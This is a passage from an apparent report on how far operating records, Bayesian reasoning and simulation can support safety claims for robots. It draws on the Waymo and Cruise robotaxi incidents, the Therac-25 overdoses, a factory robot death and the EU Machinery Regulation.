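If the failure rate λ is 3/n per hour, the chance of n hours without a failure is e⁻³, or about 5%. A higher rate makes a clean record less likely. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. One failure raises the bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

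A robot with a rate above the bound of 3/n would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. This does not imply a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/n. The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower.

The rule works for trials as well as hours, but when the number of trials, n, is small, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. When Zhu and colleagues added their checks to a physical robot, four models each caused no harm in 13 runs. For any one of those models, that result is compatible with harm in up to 21% of runs.

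### Digit's 65,000 hours

Claims Journal reports that Agility Robotics has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation with its Digit humanoids. If none of those hours included a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/65,000, or 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is in the range for PL a, the lowest performance level. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶, the limit for PL d, would take three million hours without a dangerous failure. Ten test robots running 4,000 hours a year would need 75 years. The warehouse robot's fleet of 1,000 would need nine months, but customers would already be using all of those robots.

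Even this comparison makes the record look better than it is, because a failure doesn't always cause an accident. A scanner can be broken for weeks before anyone steps in front of it. The 65,000 hours of operation were also reported without a count of falls or near misses.

The larger problem is that the earlier Digit models had to work behind physical barriers. If nobody could come within reach, they spent close to zero hours near people, and the rule of three gives no useful bound. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* describes long-term deployment as "actively proving the viability of safe human-robot teaming". The hours are good evidence that Digit can move plastic bins all day and that barriers keep people away from it, but they are hardly any evidence that people can work safely alongside it, particularly the redesigned Digit 5.

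### Rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by the rule of three would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one computer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish rates this low for software.

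They also examined a shortcut in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so engineers can't assume that the programs fail independently and multiply their failure probabilities, as they would for the two channels of a safety circuit. Measuring how often the programs fail together takes as much testing as measuring how often the whole system fails.

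*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the limit as the chance that a failure-free record will continue. If an observer starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of another m hours without one is n/(n + m). Someone who knew nothing about Digit except that it had run for 65,000 hours without a failure should therefore put the chance of another 65,000 at one half. A fleet of 1,000 warehouse robots would run that many hours in six days.

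The target failure rate for robots, 10⁻⁶ per hour, is easier to meet than the one for aircraft, 10⁻⁹ per hour, because it is a thousand times higher. A large fleet can reach three million hours, but only after the maker has released the robots.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

An assessor usually knows something besides the operating hours, such as how the maker designed the safety circuit. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the hours, but normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so much detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor commits to only one or two statements, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits them.

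Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the warehouse robot's rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at most 10⁻⁶. The most pessimistic beliefs put the 90% at exactly 10⁻⁷ and the remaining 10% just above 10⁻⁶, because a clean record then does least to separate good robots from bad ones. The odds in the robot's favour start at 9 to 1, and after n hours without a failure they are:

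odds = 9 × e^((10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷)n)

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 830,000 hours, little more than a quarter of the three million hours needed under the rule of three.

The reduction in hours depends entirely on the assessor's initial 90% confidence. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need 3.3 million hours, more than under the rule of three. After 65,000 hours, the first assessor's confidence would have risen only from 90% to 90.5%. A maker who uses this method with a short record is relying mostly on the initial judgement, so a buyer should ask what that judgement is based on. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to driverless cars. The method still assumes that future driving will resemble the driving on record.

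### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars have the best-measured record of any robot that moves among the public. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is an 82% reduction, which means the cars still had about 180 injury crashes.

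The comparison needs a human crash rate, and Waymo builds one in three steps:

- It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
- It raises the injury rate, because US regulators estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes.
- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes.

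The result is 3.77 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo. Without the second step, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%, so the correction accounts for only part of Waymo's advantage. The benchmark also fails to account for the time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober and attentive driver would be a harder comparison.

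Waymo's own researchers developed the method, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles.

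This is strong evidence for a probabilistic claim about injuries on city streets, but weaker evidence for one about deaths. Americans have about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse, as Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Waymo has driven nearly that far, but considers its mileage too small to judge fatal crashes separately.

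### Freeway construction zones

The 82% applies only to surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists six times its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The software either did not recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo stopped freeway driving, began resuming it on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

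The fix was not enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways two days later. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the state's reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into zones where people were working. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of them. At the end of November, its only remedy was still to keep them off freeways.

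None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have raised the injury rate even if Waymo had counted freeways. An average can stay low even when a rare situation leads to injuries. Suppose a car meets a certain kind of road closure once in a million miles, drives into it half the time, and injures someone one in 20 times it enters. Over 271.3 million miles, that adds about seven injury crashes to the existing 180. Waymo's reduction would slip only from 82.1% to 81.5%, even though road workers at those closures would face a car that drove in half the time.

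California was therefore right not to wait for an injury. Even if none of the 24 entries in the two recalls had involved an injury, injuries could still occur in up to 12% of entries.

The true figure could be even higher, because the entries were not independent. Fifteen of the 24 happened on three days. A closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse every car with the same software that reaches it that night. The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, so its bound is too optimistic for a fleet whose robots share the same weakness. A thousand robots working for one hour each in similar conditions provide less evidence than one robot working for a thousand hours in varied conditions.

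Flooding is another rare condition that the average hides. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a road with faster traffic.

### Updates, new sites and selection

On a strict reading, an operating record is evidence only about the software version that produced it, so every update resets the count of accident-free hours to zero. If the warehouse robot's maker updates the policy monthly, its fleet of 1,000 logs about 333,000 hours on each version. That supports a bound of 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at best, so the maker could not show 10⁻⁶ for any version, however many years the fleet ran.

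Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because each version alone would have too few for firm conclusions. This is reasonable for estimating the overall effect of its service, but it can hide a fault introduced by an update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The recall covered the software from a release on 20 August 2025 until a release on 5 November corrected the fault. If the August release introduced the fault, the millions of miles driven before it were no evidence of how the cars would behave at a school bus afterwards.

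Starting from zero is probably too strict when an update changes very little. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) shows how an assessor can carry over part of an old record by stating how sure they are that the new version is no worse. A robot maker could support such a statement by keeping the safety circuit unchanged and updating only the policy. The old hours would then still count as evidence of the circuit's failure rate, but not of how often the policy triggers it.

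Moving to a new site has a similar effect. All of Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from five metropolitan areas with little snow. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 cities. The percentage by which Waymo reduces injuries also depends on the local human drivers it is compared with. Its injury rate was fairly similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human benchmark was much higher in San Francisco. A warehouse that buys a robot based on another warehouse's record should compare the two sites' floors, their traffic and how often people come near the robot.

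A record can also mislead because of what its owner leaves out. Waymo can leave out little, since it must report every crash with an alleged injury to the regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. (Cruise, a former rival, gave regulators an incomplete account of a serious accident.) A maker that publishes only its total hours can leave out far more. It can decide what counts as an incident and announce the total after a period without incidents. Selection can also happen across companies. If 20 makers each tested a robot that just missed the target, on average one would still pass at 95% confidence, and that maker would be the one to advertise its result.

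Demonstrations are an extreme case of selective testing, because the maker chooses the floor, the lighting, the person and which take to show. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five takes. A video shows that the robot can do something, but not how often it fails.

### Testing in simulation

A maker can repeat simulated tests for every update. In statistical model checking, a computer draws scenarios at random from a stated range, simulates each one, and counts how often the robot breaks a rule. If the robot had a 1% chance of breaking a rule in each scenario, it would complete 459 scenarios without a violation less than 1% of the time, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. The rule of three uses the same reasoning with 95% confidence instead of 99%.

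Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, built this check into training. They used two standard problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a four-rotor drone to a chosen point. The rules limited quantities such as position, tilt and speed. Their program trained a neural network on a set of scenarios and checked it on new ones. If the network broke a rule in a scenario, the program added that scenario to the training set, trained the network further and restarted the check from the beginning. Once a network passed, the program widened the range of starting states and repeated the process.

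The final networks broke no rules in the check, which supports the claim, with 99% confidence, that they would break one in at most 1% of scenarios. Four networks trained by more usual methods broke the rules in 2.55% to 54.05% of scenarios, although their average scores had levelled off at similar values during training. As with Waymo's crash rate, a good average hid failures in particular situations. The training methods are harder to compare fairly, because the drone network used 1,000 processor cores for 14 hours, while the others used one core for about ten.

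For the cart, the range of starting states that passed was 6.14 times as large as the range for which a conventional controller had a mathematical guarantee. For the drone, it was 224.04 times as large. The cart's state consists of four quantities and the drone's of twelve, so if these are ratios of volume, both ranges are about 57% wider in each quantity.

A limit of 1% per scenario is also far too high for a safety function. If a scenario lasts 20 seconds, as in the physical tests with the cart, 1% allows up to 1.8 violations an hour. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would take 540 million simulated runs without a violation. That many runs may be feasible, unlike three million hours of real operation, because computers can simulate many robots at once and faster than real time. It is harder to show that the simulator models friction, sensors and people accurately enough to support that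 rate.

Curcio and colleagues tested their networks on real hardware, with a powerful fan blowing at the cart and the drone. The network trained with artificial noise in its sensors and motors flew the drone most accurately. The conventional controller had a mathematical guarantee, but it failed in the fan's wind because the real drone differed from the simplified model behind that guarantee.

Passing the statistical check did not ensure success either. Curcio and colleagues also tried the drone networks from the first stage of training, which had passed the same check over a smaller range of starting states. In a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer, neither network flew the drone through the whole course, and one crashed it. Either the course took the drone outside the range that the check had covered, or the two simulators modeled the drone's flight differently. Checking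 a wider range would help with the first problem, but only measurements on a real drone could show how it actually flies.

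## Accidents despite claimed safeguards

Safety claims based on calculated failure rates, guarded cells and long operating records have later proved false. The best-documented case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Although few people would call it a robot, its software moved equipment into place around a patient, and its maker had replaced physical safeguards with code.

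### How the Therac-25 lost its interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven of these machines in the US and Canada. Each could treat shallow tumours with an electron beam, or deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them.

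A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. One position held magnets that spread the electrons over a safe area, and another held the X-ray target and filter. A third held a mirror so the operator could aim with ordinary light while the beam was off. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could burn through a patient in under a second.

Leveson and Turner, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files. On an older model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this hazard. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software to position the turntable and check its position. One programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from code for an even older machine.

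In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it and gives each a probability. AECL assigned a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "computer selects wrong mode" and 10⁻¹¹ to "computer selects wrong energy", but did not justify either figure. If the first figure is a rate per hour, it is lower than the range of failure rates for PL e, the highest performance level.

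AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any that remained out of the analysis, so the fault tree included only computer failures caused by faulty hardware or random interference. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. By the rule of three, 2,700 hours without a failure would support an upper bound of only 1.1 × 10⁻³ failures per hour, about 280,000 times AECL's figure for the computer selecting the wrong mode.

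### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The table lists the estimated overdoses and how AECL first responded to each.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose, rads | AECL's first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 | Told the physicist that the suspected fault was impossible |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Blamed a switch |
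| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Ruled out any malfunction |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Suggested an electrical problem |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Reproduced the fault with the hospital's help |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Found a second software fault |

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL suspected a fault in one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they changed the design so that a single faulty switch could not give the computer the wrong position. AECL then told hospitals that the new design was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. It also admitted to the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

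Repairing a switch prevents only the overdoses that the switch would have caused. If software accounted for even 1% of the risk, the repair could make the machine at most 100 times safer. The machine could become 100,000 times safer only if everything apart from the switches accounted for no more than one part in 100,000 of the original risk, and AECL had never analysed the software. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose too.

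A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended a separate sensor to check the turntable without relying on the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November 1985. AECL did not install one until after the later accidents.

The claim of a 100,000-fold improvement also misled the hospital in Yakima. When a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip, the staff looked for other causes and even X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement in safety, the staff had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned. They still asked AECL, which replied on 24 February 1986 that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25". AECL gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated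 the one in Hamilton seven months earlier.

### The eight-second error

Less than a month after that letter, an experienced operator in Tyler set up a patient's ninth treatment. The overdose that followed came from a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, although she wanted "e" for electrons. She carried on to the bottom of the screen, and the software recorded that she had finished entering data.
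2. A data-entry routine loaded the settings for the strong X-ray beam and began to adjust the magnets that steer it, which took about eight seconds.
3. She noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within those eight seconds.
4. The routine should have kept checking for changes while the magnets adjusted. Because of a programming error, it stopped checking after the first short delay and missed hers.
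5. A separate task did pick up the change and turned the turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The data-entry routine finished, found the data marked as complete and let the treatment go ahead. The software appears to have had no check that the turntable matched the beam.

The screen showed a normal electron treatment. When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also displayed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. The patient was already getting up to look for help, but she could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died of complications from the overdose five months later.

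AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Therac-25 without reproducing the malfunction. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and according to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL said it knew of no other overdoses. The hospital began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator corrected the same typing mistake for another patient, who died within three weeks.

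Hager and the operator then worked out that the overdose depended on how fast she typed. AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained this. Thousands of hours of testing by slow typists would have been no evidence against this error, and the danger grew as operators learned to type faster. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients before the first accident, but by the rule of three, that record could not rule out a serious overdose rate of one patient in 170.

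### The same error with interlocks

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. A physicist at the University of Chicago, Frank Borger, had noticed that his machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students used it, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about Tyler, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription triggered the error. Independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

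This is close to a controlled experiment on the value of an interlock. The error blew some fuses on the Therac-20, which had protective circuits, and killed two people on the machine without them. The Therac-20's years of use without injuries were evidence that its interlocks worked, but could easily have been mistaken for evidence that its software was safe to reuse.

### The second software fault

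AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape open the switch beneath it. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. In September 1986 AECL told the agency that its planned changes improved safety "by many orders of magnitude".

Before AECL had installed those changes, a different error injured another patient in Yakima. The software checked the turntable's position only when a certain counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass through a setup routine, and the counter could hold no number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment. The beam came on at full energy with the mirror in place, and the patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications related to the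 overdose. The burn had the same stripes as the one from December 1985, which finally led the hospital to recognise the earlier overdose. (An AECL manager said that the planned changes would have prevented this accident too.)

In February 1987, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use. The final plan, issued that July, corrected the known errors, but its most important changes were in hardware. An independent circuit would shut off the beam after a single pulse that was too strong, a separate sensor would show where the turntable was, and an interlock would keep the beam off if the turntable was in the wrong place. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that the agency could not be certain that AECL had found every software error, but was confident that the added safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. This claim is much better than AECL's because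 it can be true even if the software still contains errors.

### The death of Wanda Holbrook

On 7 July 2015 an industrial robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches. The robots worked in six enclosed zones on an assembly line built by the Canadian company Prodomax. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan describes how the line was meant to protect people.

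A technician who needed to enter a zone pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light, which was in effect a claim that no robot could reach anyone inside. The robots in that zone stopped, and walls rose to separate it from the neighbouring zones, which kept working. The technician then locked the door open. While it was open, robots from the neighbouring zones could not enter.

That claim was based on the design of the doors, walls and control program. Prodomax later added that nobody had reported workers climbing over the walls. But the program could not protect someone who entered a zone without using its door.

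The two sides in the lawsuit agreed on what had most likely happened. A robot in zone 150 had reached over a lowered wall to pick up a hitch in zone 140. The hitch was out of line, and the robot got stuck across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150 and had to reach zone 140 to steer the robot free by hand. She should have walked round to the door of zone 140, but she climbed over the wall, whose top was only 37 inches (94 cm) above a platform in front of it.

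Zone 140 therefore still had power, and the wall on its far side, next to zone 130, stayed down. After she moved the stuck robot, sensors in zone 140 apparently registered an empty space where a hitch remained. A shift of 4 mm was enough to cause this. A robot from zone 130 reached in with the next hitch and crushed her head.

The stuck robot caused two safeguards to fail at once. It gave Holbrook a reason to cross between the zones, and it kept the wall between them from rising when she shut down zone 150. The wall and the entry procedure were therefore not independent protections in this situation.

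Within hours, someone had reprogrammed the line so that opening any door shut down all three zones. Holbrook had entered zone 150 through its door, so this change would probably have saved her. It also meant that every jam stopped more of the production line, which is presumably why the zones had been separate.

Food Manufacturing reports that OSHA fined her employer $7,000 for not using the lockout procedure. In the lawsuit, Prodomax argued that nobody could have foreseen what she did. The judge disagreed, because Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were there to stop people crossing that way. Prodomax also argued that it was "utterly impossible" to guard absolutely against a user determined to evade safety devices. The judge said this might be true but belonged to a different legal defence, and did not decide whether the line was defective. Prodomax's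 second argument is reasonable, and it applies equally to any maker that advertises a robot as unable to hurt people.

### Deaths during maintenance

Holbrook's death fits a pattern. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths by searching official accident descriptions for words such as "robot". In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim. At least 24 of the 41 deaths (59%) happened during maintenance. Of the 17 descriptions that specify the maintenance work, 12 mention clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

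Officials mentioned maintenance in their descriptions of 42% of the deaths from 1992 to 2004 and 73% of those from 2005 to 2017. Part of this rise may be due to better descriptions, because officials had much more space to write them from 2011.

These figures matter for any claim based on operating hours, because robots presumably spend far more time in production than in maintenance. If maintenance took up 5% of their hours (an invented figure), an hour of maintenance would be about 27 times as deadly as an hour of production. A warehouse robot's maker could record many hours of its robots moving boxes and learn almost nothing about what happens when a worker reaches in to free a stuck box.

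The total of 41 is uncertain. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) gives an earlier count by the US research institute Layne works for, of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. The earlier count is higher even though it covers a shorter period, probably because there is no agreed definition of a robot.

Injuries are far more common than deaths. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, only one of them for a death. At least 202 involved a robot without power, so switching a robot off does not remove every hazard. About a fifth of all claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, and another tenth were for falls, slips and trips.

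The number of claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have helped. This is plausible, but they had no data on the number of robots or the hours people spent near them, so they could not separate the effect of standards from that of other changes in Ohio's factories.

### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

After a crash, a driverless car has to reach a safe state. Moving out of traffic often seems the best choice because a car that stops in its lane can cause another crash, but this reasoning doesn't account for the possibility that someone is under the car.

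On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries. Staying still would have been safer, but the software could select that response only if it classified the crash correctly.

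According to Cruise's own summary of the regulator's findings, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the company failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the pedestrian. Electrek (2024) reports that Cruise tried to send regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, but that only part of it got through because of "internet connectivity issues". This explanation comes from Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated the matter for Cruise.

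Omitting the dragging would not have changed Cruise's crash statistics, because the collision counts as one injury crash either way. But in the incomplete account, a human driver causes the collision and the driverless car stops, so readers would have had no reason to look for a fault in how the car behaves after a collision.

SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the investigators did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive, but blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement. In notes on their report, the software engineer Dan Luu argues that the behaviour they condemn is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones would have been. If so, regulators need crash data that does not depend on what a company chooses to disclose.

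California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of the omission, and the company took its cars off the road across the US. It then recalled all 950 cars to change how the software responds to a crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) adds that the chief executive resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs.

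### Errors common to the three cases

Each of the three safety arguments left out a cause that the designers had probably not thought of as a safety matter. These were the Therac-25's software for editing prescriptions, the assembly line's sensor for detecting trailer hitches, and the Cruise car's routine for pulling over. The equivalent in the warehouse robot might be the software that controls how it responds to a stuck box.

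AECL also seems to have assumed that its safeguards were independent. Leveson and Turner suspect the company calculated its 100,000-fold improvement by multiplying the switch's probability of failure by those of the other interlocks. But these safeguards could fail together, because the same software positioned the turntable, read its switches and turned on the beam. The dose display was not an independent check either, because the overdose made the detectors read low.

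The third error was to dismiss reports of harm. When the patient in Marietta told the technician "You burned me", the technician answered that this was not possible. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her training had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. At one clinic, the machine reported as many as 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, so its warnings no longer meant much.

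Only AECL could connect the accidents, because each hospital knew about its own patients and little else. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. According to a congressional study that Leveson and Turner cite, the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

The reports should have changed AECL's mind quickly. Suppose its engineers were 99.9% sure that the machine could not overdose anyone, and that an unexplained burn was 100 times as likely if they were wrong. The odds that it could overdose someone start at 1 to 999. One burn raises them to about 1 to 10, and a second, independent one to about 10 to 1. By the time AECL wrote to Yakima, there had been three. But if someone regards an overdose as strictly impossible, the odds start at zero, and no number of burns can raise them because zero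 times 100 is still zero.

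## What regulators and advertising law demand

Product-safety law sets out what a maker has to show before selling a robot. If the maker says that the robot cannot do harm and this is untrue, advertising and liability law determine what the maker risks. Neither kind of law requires a robot that can never hurt anyone, so a maker who promises one goes beyond the legal requirements and may have to pay if the promise is false.

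### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, new robots sold in the EU will have to comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. Launer and Karrasch (2026), in *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, warn that the regulation has no transition period, which could cause trouble for older models still on sale.

Mahler (2024) observes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the law does not rely on the word "robot". But nearly every robot meets its definition of machinery, which is roughly a powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application. The law excludes cars and many household appliances. A home humanoid such as NEO might count as an appliance, in which case EU rules on electrical or radio equipment would govern its safety instead. A maker may show a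 noncompliant robot at a trade fair if a visible sign says that it does not comply.

The core of the law is a list of essential health and safety requirements. A robot must meet them when the owner installs and maintains it properly and uses it as intended, or in ways the maker could reasonably foresee. Even full compliance therefore supports only a claim about safety under those conditions. The CE mark on the finished robot is the maker's statement that it meets the requirements, not that it cannot hurt anyone.

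Several new requirements apply to robots in particular. A control system that changes its own behaviour must not take the robot outside the task and movement space the maker defined, or change the limits of its safety functions. It must also record data about safety-related decisions, which the maker must keep for a year. A driverless mobile robot must either stay in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles, and a supervisor must be able to stop it remotely. The maker must also consider the psychological stress of working near the robot.

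Mahler points out a difficulty with the limit on tasks and movement. The user, not the maker, usually decides what a robot does and where, and both can change from day to day. This is especially true of a robot that takes spoken requests. If the maker defines the robot's task as "household work", the limit excludes almost nothing.

### The presumption of conformity

The essential requirements are general, so engineers get the figures they need from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has officially listed. If a maker follows one, such as ISO 10218, the authorities presume that the robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

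Following a standard is voluntary. A maker may use another solution and show in its technical file that it works. This takes more effort, and without the presumption of conformity the maker has to justify each point to any authority that asks.

The presumption applies only to requirements that the standard covers. Standards bodies wrote most of the current standards for the old directive, so they have been comparing about 670 of them with the new law. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that the Commission will add restrictions where a standard does not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A maker could then follow a listed standard in full and still have no presumption for the part of the robot that learns.

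The same minutes describe a dispute that could affect robots without fences. A draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic machinery standard, would allow other safeguards where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. France argued that this conflicts with the Regulation, which requires physical barriers. Others replied that guards should not be the only acceptable solution. The group agreed only that the draft needed work.

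### Who checks the robot

For most machines, the maker is the only one who checks compliance before sale. It assesses the risks, compiles the technical file, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Outside assessment is compulsory only for the categories in Part A of the law's first annex. An independent organisation called a notified body, which a member state has approved for this work, then examines the design, the individual machine or the maker's quality system. (Part B lists further categories that need a notified body unless the maker follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements.)

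According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, Part A has six categories. Four cover familiar equipment, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two cover systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One of these is for systems sold separately, and the other is for systems built into a machine.

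Robots as such are not on the list, and the learned policy that decides where the warehouse robot puts a heavy box is not a safety function. The maker may therefore assess the robot, including that policy, without outside help. If a notified body took part, its identification number must follow the CE mark, so a buyer can check for it there.

Authorities can inspect the maker's file later, and may demand source code if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand. The hand-written code that Figure replaced with a neural network would have met this definition, but the network does not, which shows that the law is still largely written for programs an inspector can read. This gap probably matters less than it seems, because authorities can still demand any other documents they need, such as test results.

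### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

Suppose the maker replaces the warehouse robot's scanner with cameras and a network that detects people. The maker trains the network, freezes its parameters, and ships the same version to every customer. The network uses machine learning to perform a safety function. Whether a notified body must assess it depends on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which the Regulation does not define.

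Launer and Karrasch read the phrase narrowly, excluding fully trained systems that no longer develop. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads it broadly, covering systems that can adapt their behaviour regardless of when the learning took place. Intertek's *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* adds that a system with fixed parameters may count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Launer and Karrasch's firm advises machine builders and Intertek sells assessments, so both have commercial interests here.

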